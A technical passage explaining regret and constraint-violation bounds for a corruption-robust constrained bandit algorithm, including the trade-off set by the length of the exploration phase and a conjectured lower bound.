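All three cases require that a strictly safe choice exists, meaning one whose average cost is below the threshold in every round. In the last case, that choice must be a single arm. The learner doesn't need to know which choice it is, but the C term in the regret bound is inversely proportional to its slack.

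Regret is worse in the last case because the learner may see misleading costs for an arm and then stop pulling it. After N pulls of an arm, corruption can shift its average cost by up to about C/N. The algorithm therefore begins by pulling every arm about √T times. Over a million rounds with C = 100, that means 1,000 pulls per arm, which limits the shift to about 0.1.

A longer first phase lowers regret but adds violations, because the learner pulls unsafe arms as often as safe ones in that phase. Raising the pulls per arm from 1,000 to about 31,600 lowers the order of the regret bound from 101,000 to 35,000 and raises the order of the violation bound from 1,100 to 31,700.

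The constants left out of the table are large. With ten arms, one constraint, δ = 0.05 and no corruption, the full violation bound for the last case exceeds T until T reaches about 165,000. No single violation can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative before that point. After a million rounds it is about 425,000, an average of 0.42 per round. The actual violation may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee a small total in a run of ordinary length.

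It is also unknown whether the C√T term in the regret can be improved. The paper conjectures that if C is of order √T and the learner observes only the pulled arm, no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation at order √T.
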